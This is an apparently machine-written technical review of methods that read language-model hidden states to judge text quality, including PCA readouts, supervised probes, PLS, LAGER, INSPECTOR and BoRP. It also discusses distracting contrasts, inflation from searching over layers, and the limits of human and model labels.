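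If a readout separates the better text from the worse one 80 per cent of the time, a single labelled pair gives the right sign with 80 per cent probability, and taking the majority of five pairs raises that to 94 per cent. Finding the sign therefore still requires some labels, but far fewer than RepEval needs.

### Results within a dataset

Maiya and colleagues tested 15 chat models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters. Three of the six main datasets were Newsroom, SummEval and HANNA, whose ratings they converted into pairwise comparisons. The other three test common sense. The task in ROCStories is to choose the ending that fits a short story. MCTACO has questions about time, such as how long something takes, and CaTeRS has questions about which of two events came first.

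They also used MT-Bench, with the majority vote of the human raters as the correct answer. Both the PCA readout and a supervised probe reached an F1 of about 0.8. If the better answer comes first half the time and errors are equally common in either order, this equals a pairwise accuracy of about 0.8.

Maiya and colleagues compare this figure with the 80 per cent agreement among human raters. This makes the readout look slightly better than it is, because a majority vote is less noisy than one rater's vote and therefore easier to predict. If every rater independently matches the consensus with the same probability, 80 per cent agreement between raters implies that each matches the consensus about 89 per cent of the time.

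On the six main datasets, the PCA readout was compared with several ways of prompting the same model. For the text-quality datasets, one method prompted the model for a grade from 1 to 5, and another, G-Eval, averaged the possible grades weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For all six datasets, a third method prompted the model to pick the better of two choices and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2", averaged over both orders. The PCA readout agreed with the human labels better than prompting did for every model except the smallest Qwen. Within a family, a small model's readout almost always beat prompting a much larger model.

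This agrees with Sheng and colleagues' RepEval results, and the comparison is fairer than theirs because neither method had labelled examples. But the prompted models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Maiya and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as models get better at following instructions.

Maiya and colleagues also trained supervised probes on the same centred differences, using logistic regression and 5,000 labelled pairs from each dataset. These probes did even better than PCA, and the gain was larger for text quality than for common sense. The researchers suggest that ratings of qualities such as empathy are more subjective, so labels help a probe match the particular raters.

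Part of this gain may come from overlap between the training and test texts. The paper describes splitting each dataset at random, and the same text can appear in many pairs. Newsroom has only 420 rated summaries, so 5,000 pairs would use each of them about 24 times on average. If the split was by pair, most test pairs would consist of summaries that also appeared in the labelled training pairs, and the probe could have learned which individual summaries people liked. PCA cannot exploit this overlap because it does not use the labels.

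Maiya and colleagues also fine-tuned the three Gemma models on 5,000 examples, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The supervised probes beat both versions at every model size. The fine-tuned models did worse than even the PCA readouts on text quality, but were much more competitive on common sense. Each fine-tuning run went through the examples only once, and Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes when labels are plentiful. The result favours probes when labels are scarce, but doesn't show that fine-tuning is worse in general.

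All these readouts were tested on the kind of text they were fitted to. Maiya and colleagues also tested them on other datasets and on misleading answers, and separately checked whether removing the direction changes what the model writes.

### The jump between layers

Maiya and colleagues fitted the supervised probe and the PCA readout at every layer of the Gemma and Llama models on MT-Bench. The supervised probe's F1 rose smoothly and levelled off 40 to 50 per cent of the way through the model. The PCA readout's F1 stayed at about 0.5 for several layers and then jumped to about 0.8. Within each family, the jump came earlier in larger models.

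They explain the jump by salience, which in this literature means how much of the variance a feature accounts for. A supervised probe can use the judgement contrast as soon as it exists, but PCA can only find it once it is the largest contrast.

The accuracy of a readout from the first principal component can jump between layers even if nothing in the model changes suddenly. Suppose the variance along the judgement contrast grows steadily from 1 to 9 across the layers, while the variance along an unrelated, perpendicular contrast stays at 5. When the judgement's variance is 4.9, the first component is the unrelated contrast and the readout performs at chance. Once it reaches 5.1, the first component is the judgement and the readout works. A supervised probe would improve only gradually.

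The smooth supervised curve supports this explanation. If the model had begun to compute a judgement only at the layer where the PCA readout jumps, the supervised curve should have jumped there too. So in the layers just before the jump, the information was already present but PCA missed it.

The readout's success at the last layer therefore depends on the judgement contrast being larger than the other contrasts, and the layer curves don't show how much larger it is. If the difference is small, a different prompt or collection of texts could make another contrast larger.

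### The case against trusting the largest contrast

The main objection to reading preferences this way starts from exactly this dependence. It has three premises:

1. PCA returns the contrast with the largest variance.
2. Nothing in the method guarantees that this contrast is the model's judgement.
3. The prompt or the texts can make some other contrast larger.

Therefore the readout may follow something other than the judgement, and a researcher without labels would have no way of noticing.

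The first premise is true by definition. One might hope to avoid the problem by using CCS, which looks for a logical property instead of a large variance. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that a CCS probe gives to the two opposite answers, it minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. The probe should therefore be consistent and confident.

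But PCA rewards nearly the same things, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show. Let X and Y be the projections of the centred φ⁺ and φ⁻ onto some direction. Then

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency.

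Neither property is specific to judgements. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can minimise the CCS loss while tracking any yes-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions that contain the word "banana", and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to all others. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. This establishes the second premise for CCS, while PCA has no term that refers to judgement. However, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that a real model's hidden states contain such a direction or that training would find it.

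To test this, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The PCA readout classified the reviews accurately without the extra word, but with it, accuracy fell to chance and the readout instead separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

Both halves of a contrast pair contain the same extra word, but Laurito and colleagues suggest that its effect doesn't cancel because the model also represents combinations of features. Centring fully removes the wording contrast only if it is the same in every pair. Asserting "positive" instead of "negative" might change the hidden state by s + r after "Banana" and by s − r after "Shed". Centring would then remove the average, s, but leave +r and −r. If r is longer than j, the first component points along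 r.

Real prompts are unlikely to contain random added words, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural addition. They wrote in the prompt that Alice, an expert on film reviews, thought the review was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. The PCA readout then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. It may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the asserted answer, but that would be just as useless for judging reviews.

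Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similarly clear result from a model trained to follow instructions. In another test, the prompt described Alice as someone who always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers about companies, but PCA stayed accurate.

A distracting contrast can also come from the texts themselves. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) studied COPA, a commonsense test that asks which of two choices is the more likely cause or effect of an event. The prompts end in "choice 1" or "choice 2", much like those of Maiya and colleagues. In Llama-2-7b, accuracy was only 54 per cent with the first principal component of the differences and 71 per cent with the second.

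To find out what was interfering, Schouten and Bloem used a method closely related to PCA and looked at the examples with the most extreme scores. The first direction tracked whether the asserted choice was pleasant or unpleasant, such as whether guests are gracious or go hungry when a host serves dinner. The second tracked plausibility, with 70 per cent accuracy.

This is the most worrying case for text quality, because it can happen without a misleading prompt. Two stories or chatbot answers usually differ in tone, subject and length as well as in quality, and any of these could be the largest contrast. But Maiya and colleagues' readouts did well on commonsense questions in a similar format with newer models, most of them larger, so the format alone doesn't cause the failure.

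### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues propose removing distracting contrasts without labels. They average the two hidden states in each contrast pair, cluster the averages, and centre and rescale each cluster separately before running PCA. In the banana example, the prompts with "Banana" would form one cluster and those with "Shed" another. The average wording contrast is s + r in the first and s − r in the second, so centring within clusters removes both s and r. The judgement remains because it has both signs in each cluster.

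The table gives their accuracy results for Mistral-7B. The first two rows use film reviews. The last two use CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, with a plain prompt and with a prompt that presents the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith.

| Test | PCA | PCA with cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
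| Statements, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Statements, Professor Smith prompt | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The method almost solves the problem of random words. With Alice's opinion, it raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.56 to 0.77 but hardly helps PCA. It doesn't change the gap between the plain and Professor Smith prompts. Laurito and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because that test has no distracting feature to remove. The prompt changes whose knowledge the model represents, and a readout of text quality could similarly reflect the standards of whatever character the prompt suggests.

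Cluster normalisation could make it harder to recover preferences. It assumes that the average of a contrast pair's hidden states contains no information about the judgement. But when a model processes both texts before the last token, both hidden states may already encode which choice is better. The algorithm could then group the pairs by which choice is better. The judgement contrast would have the same sign within each cluster, and centring would remove it.

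### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Canavan and colleagues tested PCA and CCS on prompts close to those of Maiya and colleagues. They showed Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a maths problem, labelled Response 1 and Response 2, and asked whether the first was more correct. They then added features unrelated to correctness. When the prompt mentioned a professor's answer that matched a randomly chosen response, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one response usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a different grammatical tense by less than two. Cluster normalisation did not noticeably improve PCA or CCS when the professor's answer was in the prompt.

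They also studied features that occur naturally in texts. On a collection of political statements, the PCA readout matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even when the prompt was only about accuracy. Prompting the model led to the same mistake, so the problem is not specific to PCA.

These experiments used a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Maiya and colleagues used chat models, whose instruction training may make the property named in the prompt more salient. Farquhar and colleagues had difficulty distracting an instruction-trained model, which also suggests this, but nobody in these studies ran the professor test on chat models judging the quality of summaries or stories.

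Methods that use no labels can also fail when the intended criterion isn't salient to the model at all. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) label data without human help by searching for consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot answers, a model trained on such labels agreed with the majority of four human raters more often than one trained on individual human annotations. But when the "better" poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Without labels, a method can find a notion of quality that the model already has, but it can't discover what a particular magazine or teacher wants.

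Schouten and Bloem offer a partial check that needs no labels. Their method gives each direction an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the two halves of each pair differ in opposite ways along that direction. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the data probably contain only one important contrast. For COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, which was a reason to look more closely. But one large eigenvalue doesn't identify the contrast, and a random word or Alice's opinion could also produce one.

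Labelling some pairs is a more reliable check. A readout that is right 80 per cent of the time has about a 97 per cent chance of getting at least 35 of 50 labelled pairs right. One that is right only half the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so, even if we choose whichever sign gives the higher score. These 50 pairs would show which sign is correct and expose a readout that tracks something unrelated to quality, but they would not expose one that tracks a surface feature that correlates with quality.

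## Supervised probes and the choice of layer, token and compression

A direction fitted to human ratings usually agrees with them better than one that PCA finds without labels, as Maiya and colleagues found with supervised probes. Fitting also involves more choices. A researcher has to decide which layer and token to read, whether to compress the hidden states first, and which kind of probe to use. Once the hidden states are stored, trying hundreds of combinations takes little computation, but the best score among them tends to overstate how good the winning probe is.

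### Logistic and ridge probes

The two most common probes both have the form w·h + b, but they predict different kinds of label.

A ridge probe predicts a number, such as a rating from 1 to 5. It chooses w and b to minimise

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the rating of text i. The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty limits overfitting, in which a probe matches the texts it was fitted to but not new ones.

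A logistic probe predicts a yes-no label, such as "good" or "not good". It converts the score into a probability

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

so a score of 0 means 50 per cent and a score of 2 means 88 per cent. Fitting makes the observed labels as probable as possible, usually with the same penalty on w. For ratings from 1 to 5, one can fit five logistic probes, one per grade, and choose the most probable grade. This ignores the order of the grades, so calling a 5 a 4 counts as just as wrong as calling it a 1.

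The penalty affects some directions more than others. Compared with a fit that has no penalty, ridge multiplies the weight on each principal component of the hidden states by

σ² / (σ² + λ)

where σ² is the variance along that component. With λ = 1, a component with variance 9 keeps 90 per cent of its weight and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20 per cent. A ridge probe therefore relies less on directions in which the texts hardly vary, but it can still use them.

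### PCA as compression, and partial least squares

In RepEval and in Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised readout, the score comes directly from PCA. Other researchers use PCA only to compress the hidden states. They project each text's hidden state onto the first k components and fit a probe to the k projections. The labels affect how the probe weights the components, but not which components PCA keeps.

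Compressing hidden states with PCA before training a probe can discard the quality signal. Suppose that the hidden states of a set of texts vary along three perpendicular directions, with a variance of 100 for topic, 25 for length and 1 for quality. The first two components are topic and length, which together account for more than 99 per cent of the variance. A probe trained on only those two components cannot recover quality, however many labels it is given. A ridge probe trained on the full vectors could still find it.

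Compression can still be worthwhile because a probe with 50 inputs is less likely to overfit than one with thousands. How much information is lost depends on k, the number of components kept, and on the number of texts. Sixty-eight texts can vary in at most 67 directions, so keeping 50 components discards little, but keeping only five could discard almost any of the information the probe needs.

Partial least squares (PLS) is a third option, which uses the labels to choose the directions. Its first direction is the unit vector u whose projections have the largest covariance with the ratings:

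Cov(u·h, y) = correlation × (spread of u·h) × (spread of y)

PCA chooses a direction u using only the spread of u·h, whereas PLS also uses the correlation between u·h and the ratings. In the example, if quality has a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings and topic and length have none, the first PLS direction is quality. PLS then removes what that direction explains and finds the next one. When the labels are just "good" and "bad", the first PLS direction is the mean difference from the section on PCA.

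PLS still favours directions with a large spread, which matters when labels are scarce. With 50 texts, a feature unrelated to quality typically has a chance correlation of about 0.14 with the ratings. If topic has a spread of 10 and quality a spread of 1, their covariances with the ratings would be about 1.4 and 0.6 in units of the ratings' spread, so the first direction would be mostly topic. Topic's typical chance covariance would fall below quality's covariance only with more than about 280 texts.

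### INSPECTOR

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigate whether a small model's hidden states can substitute for the judgements of a much larger model. Their system, INSPECTOR, uses PCA for compression.

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers questions from GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths) and GPQA (graduate-level science).
2. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, grades each answer from 1 to 5 on semantic consistency with the question, logicality, informativeness, fluency and factuality.
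3. For each aspect, Li and colleagues discard answers at random until all five grades are equally common.
4. A small model reads the question, the answer and a request for a grade. Li and colleagues record its hidden states at every layer and pool them over the tokens, using the mean, the minimum, the maximum, all three joined together, or the last token alone.
5. PCA reduces each pooled vector to 50 numbers, to which they add a few summary statistics, such as the vector's length.
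6. They fit a logistic probe to each combination of layer and pooling and rank the combinations by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on most of the data and testing on the part left out. They then try joining the best layers together and compare four types of classifier.

The small models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues measured agreement with DeepSeek's grades by computing F1 for each class and averaging the results, weighted by class size. The table shows this score as a percentage, averaged over the five aspects and three question sets. In the two-class version, grades 4 and 5 count as high and the rest as low.

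| Small model | Two classes, prompted | Two classes, probe | Five classes, prompted | Five classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 78 | 18 | 52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46 | 78 | 13 | 49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 81 | 18 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 78 | 23 | 51 |

Li and colleagues summarise the probes' results as 80 to 90 per cent with two classes and about 50 to 60 per cent with five. The averages in the table are all near or just below the bottom of those ranges, and only 24 of the 60 two-class results reach 80 per cent. The probes still did far better than prompting, even though 13 of the 15 datasets had fewer than 100 labelled answers per grade. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended chatbot requests, Qwen3-1.7B's two-class results averaged 77 per cent with probes and 52 per cent with prompting.

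The prompted small models did about as badly as guessing, which scores roughly 20 per cent with five equal classes. So did one trained baseline, RoBERTa, an older language model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the same grades. Its two-class F1 was between 44 and 47 per cent for every aspect. Answering "low" every time would score 45 per cent, because three of the five grades count as low. RoBERTa had apparently learned nothing, so we can learn little from this baseline about how probes compare with a well-trained alternative.

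Li and colleagues recommend averaging over tokens and using logistic regression, based mainly on a comparison for one aspect of MATH. But in their list of 30 winning configurations, the mean won 17 times and the last token 13 times, and the last token won more often with two classes. The clearest pattern is that every winner was a linear classifier, although random forests and small neural networks were also tested.

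Li and colleagues also tested whether the probes are useful for choosing training data. Qwen3-1.7B probes marked each of Llama-3-8B's answers as high or low on the five aspects, so each answer had a total score from 0 to 5. Li and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 10 per cent of answers, the top 20 per cent, and so on. The probes worked about as well as DeepSeek's grades for selecting answers, and both generally beat random selection, though not at every subset size.

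Such a filter can be useful even if it is often wrong. DeepSeek gave about 85 per cent of the GSM8K answers the top grade for logicality. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the good and the bad answers. Of 100 answers, it keeps 68 good ones and 3 bad ones, which raises the share of good answers from 85 to 96 per cent. But it also rejects 29 answers, 17 of which are good. Losing that many good answers is acceptable when answers are plentiful, but not when each verdict matters.

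### Does judging take less capacity than writing?

Li and colleagues propose the Semantic Capacity Asymmetry Hypothesis, which holds that accurate evaluation requires significantly less semantic capacity than generation. Their argument can be written as follows:

1. Small models, when prompted, write poor evaluations.
2. Probes on the same models' hidden states agree well with a strong judge.
3. So the small models represent what evaluation requires, even though they lack the capacity to generate it.

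Therefore evaluation requires less capacity than generation.

The first two premises are roughly right, but the third doesn't follow from them. As with RepEval, only the probes had labelled examples, so some of the gap must come from those labels rather than from a difference between judging and writing. Li and colleagues also never measured how much capacity either task requires, which would mean finding the smallest model that can judge answers to some standard and the smallest that can write answers to the same standard.

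It is also unclear whether the probes evaluate the answers. The small model reads the question too, so a probe could learn that hard questions usually get bad answers and predict the grade from the question alone. A probe given only the question would have been a good test of this. Two results make it more plausible that the probes rely on shallow cues like question difficulty. The probes did about equally well on models that differ 13-fold in size, which would be surprising if the scores depended on the model following the reasoning. And the best two-class probe for logicality on GPQA read layer 3 of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. A model that small has probably not checked the logic of a graduate-level science answer by its third layer.

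The hypothesis may still be true, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but the experiments show only that small models' hidden states contain information that predicts DeepSeek's grades. Those grades are a stand-in for human ones, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found that on subjective criteria model judges reach only 58 to 66 per cent of human agreement.

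### BoRP

In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and Wu (2026) of Alibaba use human labels and partial least squares (PLS) to measure how satisfied users were with conversations with the company's assistant. They put a conversation and a scoring rubric into a prompt and make a contrast pair like those of Maiya and colleagues, with one copy ending in the score "5" and the other in "1". They take the difference between the last token's hidden states in the two copies, and PLS with five components maps it to a score. PLS also receives the length of the difference vector and its distance from the average. Longer vectors tended to have higher ratings, and vectors far from the average tended to have extreme ratings, whether high or low.

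The main test used 700 conversations rated by senior experts. Sun and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.796 for the readout from Qwen3-14B. With prompting instead, it was 0.619 for the same model and 0.733 for the much larger Qwen3-Max. The readout from the smaller Qwen3-8B reached 0.727, at an estimated cost of $4 per 100,000 conversations, compared with $124 for Qwen3-Max.

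When Sun and colleagues replaced PLS with PCA, alpha fell from 0.796 to 0.552. They attribute this to topic, which varies more between conversations than satisfaction does, as in the example above. They don't say how many PCA components they used. If it was five, as for PLS, the compression was much stronger than INSPECTOR's, which may explain why alpha fell so far. Alpha also fell, to 0.615, when they didn't resample the training data to include more conversations with unusual ratings, since most get middling ones.

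These results are good, but the rubric rates the user's reaction, which isn't exactly text quality. It gives a 5 when the user clearly praises the answer, a 2 when the user points out errors or repeats the question, and a 1 for insults or total rejection. A readout could do well by detecting thanks and complaints in the user's messages, without measuring the quality of the assistant's answers. Sun and colleagues also don't explain how they split the 700 conversations between fitting and testing. Their second test, on the public dataset HelpSteer2, used only verbosity ratings, so it doesn't show that the method generalises to other kinds of quality.

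### Probes against probability-weighted ratings

A prompted judge is a weak baseline if it has to give a single whole number. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 models rate answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each, with some randomness in the sampling. Even the most consistent models gave an answer their most common rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and others did so 40 to 50 per cent of the time.

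Ties were also common. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated two answers to the same prompt separately on a scale from 1 to 5, it gave them the same rating in 43 per cent of cases. In 50 per cent, it gave the higher rating to the answer that GPT-4 preferred. A scale from 1 to 10 reduced ties to 27 per cent.

G-Eval's method solves both problems without any training, by averaging the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities:

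score = Σ s · P(s)

If a model gives a rating of 7 a probability of 0.9 and a rating of 8 a probability of 0.1, the weighted rating is 7.1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it is 7.4. The most probable rating is 7 in both cases, but the weighted ratings separate the two answers, and they don't change from run to run.

Girrbach and colleagues compared these weighted ratings with linear probes that read the hidden state at the position where the rating would begin. They trained one set of probes on preferred and rejected answers from Tülu, a large preference dataset. The table compares these probes with the other methods. For pairs of answers, it gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks, with ties in the written ratings broken at random. For single answers, it gives the average Pearson correlation with human or GPT-4 ratings on seven benchmarks, which is 1 only when the scores lie on a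 straight line against the ratings. For lists, it gives the Spearman correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking of 22 answers to each prompt.

| Test | Model | Written rating, 1–10 | Weighted rating | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pairs | Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Single answers | Phi-4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Single answers | Qwen3-14B | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
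| Lists | Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Lists | Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.46 |

With Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the probe is hardly better than the weighted rating on pairs and lists, and much worse on single answers. With Qwen3-14B, the probe works even though the weighted ratings fail. A probe therefore seems most useful when a model's output probabilities are unreliable, and checking this would require some labelled examples.

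Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the probes do badly on single answers because they were trained only on the labels "good" and "bad", which pushes their outputs towards the two extremes and lowers the Pearson correlation. This would not affect a ranking, and the probes did do better on lists, but the lists also came from Tülu prompts, which favoured these probes. Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes to separate the answers of strong models from those of weak ones. On lists, these did slightly worse than written ratings, with correlations of 0.33 for Phi-4 and 0.37 for Qwen3-14B. A ridge probe fitted to graded ratings would be a fairer comparison on single answers.

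Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a similar contrast with logistic probes on 50 open models. On eight benchmarks of paired answers, the models' written verdicts agreed with human labels 58 per cent of the time, or 63 per cent when averaged over both orders of the answers. The probes reached 69 per cent. When the models graded single answers against a rubric, the probes had no consistent advantage. They raised agreement by 0.017 on one set of human ratings from India and lowered it by 0.053 on another.

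Mukherjee and Sitaram's explanation is that a judge comparing two answers can be swayed by their order or length, which a probe can learn to correct, whereas a judge rating a single answer has no second answer to compare it with. This can't explain the gains on pairs in the table, because Girrbach and colleagues' judges rated each answer separately. Those gains probably come mostly from breaking ties, since for Phi-4 the weighted ratings did just as well. BoRP's probes did help with single ratings, but they had been fitted to the same rating scale on which they were tested.

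### LAGER

LAGER, a method from *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), uses the inner layers without fitting a direction. It extends the weighted rating to every layer.

A model normally multiplies its last hidden state by an output matrix to get a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. LAGER applies the same matrix to the hidden states of all layers at the position where the rating would appear. It keeps only the logits of the possible ratings, such as "1" to "5", and adds them up with one weight per layer:

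z(s) = Σ aₗ · (logit of rating s at layer l)

It then converts these sums into probabilities and computes the weighted rating as before.

A probe learns thousands of weights that define a new direction. LAGER uses the model's existing directions for writing "1", "2" and so on, and learns at most one weight per layer, or 33 for a 32-layer model. Lai and colleagues also tested a version that weights all layers equally and learns no weights. With so few parameters, LAGER can fit few of a dataset's peculiarities, but it misses any information about quality that lies outside the directions for the rating tokens.

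Lai and colleagues tested six open models on three datasets of human ratings. The average Spearman correlation for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.519 with written ratings, 0.495 with ordinary weighted ratings and 0.570 with LAGER. For Mistral-7B the figures were 0.264, 0.277 and 0.352. Some models gained less. For Mistral-Small-24B, LAGER raised the correlation from 0.530 with weighted ratings to 0.540. Weighting the layers equally did nearly as well as using learned weights for most models, but for InternLM3-8B it did worse than using the last layer alone.

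This seems to conflict with Mukherjee and Sitaram's finding that inner layers don't help with single answers. They point out that the tasks and methods differ, and suggest that inner layers help whenever the error arises at the output stage, for instance because the probabilities of the rating tokens are badly calibrated. Their single-answer test also had only 80 human scores in each set, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few hundredths.

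### How a search inflates the score

Lai and colleagues report that at least one intermediate layer always agreed with human ratings better than the last layer did, but that the best layer varied between datasets. Some of this would happen even if all the layers were equally good, because the best of many measured scores is likely to be partly due to luck. The same applies to RepEval's search over layers and tokens.

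Reporting only the best of many probes inflates accuracy most when the test set is small. Suppose 50 probes all have a true accuracy of 75 per cent and make their errors independently. If we test each on 27 texts, the best score will average about 92 per cent. With 600 texts, it would average about 79 per cent. Real probes make overlapping errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but researchers often try many more than 50 probes.

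Ordinary cross-validation gives a fair estimate for one probe setup chosen in advance, because each text is scored by a probe fitted without it. But if we cross-validate 50 setups and report the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, because chance probably helped make it the highest.

Nested cross-validation solves the problem by treating the search as part of the fitting:

1. Divide the texts into five parts and set one aside.
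2. Use only the other four parts to compare all the layers, poolings, compressions and classifiers, by cross-validation within those parts.
3. Fit the winner on the four parts and test it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five results.

The texts in step 3 weren't used to choose the winner, so luck in the search can't inflate the result. The average over the five rounds estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. If the rounds choose very different layers, the choice is probably mostly noise. A single test set that nobody looks at until the end also prevents luck in the search from inflating the result, but it gives a less precise estimate.

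The advantage of choosing the best layer can disappear on held-out data. For each of their two sets of single-answer ratings, Mukherjee and Sitaram used part of the data to choose the best layer for each model, then compared it with the last layer on the rest. The chosen layer did better for 52 per cent of the models on one set and 50 per cent on the other, as one would expect if it were no better than the last layer.

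INSPECTOR searches many configurations: for Qwen3-1.7B, 28 layers and five poolings give 140 combinations, before counting classifiers, their settings and joined layers. Li and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of each dataset for testing and refitted PCA and the scaling in each fold of cross-validation. But they don't mention nested cross-validation or say whether they ranked the layers and chose the final configuration using only the other 80 per cent. If they did, the search didn't inflate the test results, but if the test answers also influenced the choice, the reported figures are too high by an unknown amount.

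The results would be imprecise in either case, because balancing the grades left only 17 to 142 answers in each test set. The test set for fluency on MATH had 27. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 96.3 per cent there and the 8-billion-parameter one 92.7 per cent, which Li and colleagues take as a warning against relying on scale. The two models differed by only one answer, with 26 and 25 correct.

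## Agreement with human raters and its limits

The argument's second premise is that the labels measure quality, which depends partly on who gave them. The labels come from single users, panels of raters, experts and other language models, and agreement with each supports a different conclusion. When the people giving the labels disagree, even good labels limit how accurate a readout can appear.

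### Whose judgement the labels record

In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, participants wrote their own prompts and rated the replies they received (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). A readout that agrees with these ratings can predict what the person who wrote the prompt would like. Nobody else rated the same conversation, so the ratings don't show whether other people would like the same reply.

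Averaging over a panel removes much of the noise in individual ratings, but it also removes real differences of opinion. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 requests. They had GPT-4.1 predict each person's ratings of 50 of these requests. Without examples, its predictions were off by 26 points on average. Showing it the panel's average ratings of the other 100 requests reduced the error only to 25 points, while showing it the person's own ratings of those requests reduced it to 20. A readout that matches a panel's average can therefore still be wrong about many individual readers.

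Experts provide a more informed standard, but they also disagree. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), ten writing teachers, literary agents and trained writers judged 48 short stories, with three experts per story. They applied 14 yes-no tests, such as whether the ending feels natural and earned and whether the story avoids clichés. Their agreement on single tests, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 and averaged 0.41. They agreed more on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. A score's agreement with the experts' total is therefore better evidence that it measures quality than its agreement with their answers on one test, such as coherence, where kappa was 0.27.

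Labels from another model are the hardest to interpret. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated human and machine-written stories on 11 dimensions of creativity. The people's ratings of the two groups differed significantly on only two dimensions, both in favour of the machine-written stories. The model's ratings differed significantly from the people's on all 11, and it systematically favoured machine-written text. A probe that reproduced the model's ratings perfectly would have the same bias. The DeepSeek grades that Li and colleagues used for INSPECTOR raise the same problem, because a probe fitted to them can at best reproduce DeepSeek's judgements with less compute.

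Researchers can reduce the risk by checking the model against people first. *CreativityPrism* (2025) uses a model to apply the 14 creative-writing tests, but keeps only those on which experts agreed with a kappa of at least 0.4 and the model passed a statistical test for replacing a human annotator. The first condition alone rules out eight of the 14.

### JudgeBreak

*JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, compares probes with other automatic judges in 95 settings, covering creative writing, summarisation, safety, ten languages and 33 writing genres. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B had an average pairwise accuracy of 78.1 per cent. The best alternative, either a reward model or GPT-5.4 prompted without examples, averaged 70.1 per cent. The gap was much larger on specialised texts such as academic reviews and advertising copy, at 85 per cent against 57 per cent.

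The probes won only 43 of the 95 settings, however, so their average lead of 8 points must depend partly on very large wins. The biggest reported gap is on expert-rated creative writing, where the probes reached 96 per cent and reward models 11 to 15 per cent on 14 dimensions of quality. If each dimension counts as a setting and the 70.1 per cent belongs to a reward model, those 14 gaps would add about 12 points to the average lead, and the reward model would have to be about 5 points ahead, on average, in the other 81 settings. If the 70.1 per cent belongs to GPT-5.4, this calculation doesn't apply, and the abstract gives no creative-writing figure for that judge.

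The probes' accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of layer. Across six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, choosing the layer by cross-validation raised accuracy by 8 points on average, although the best layers for one architecture didn't carry over to another. This gain is as large as the probes' lead over the best alternative, so if the gain for Qwen3-32B was about average, its probes would have roughly tied with that alternative without layer selection.

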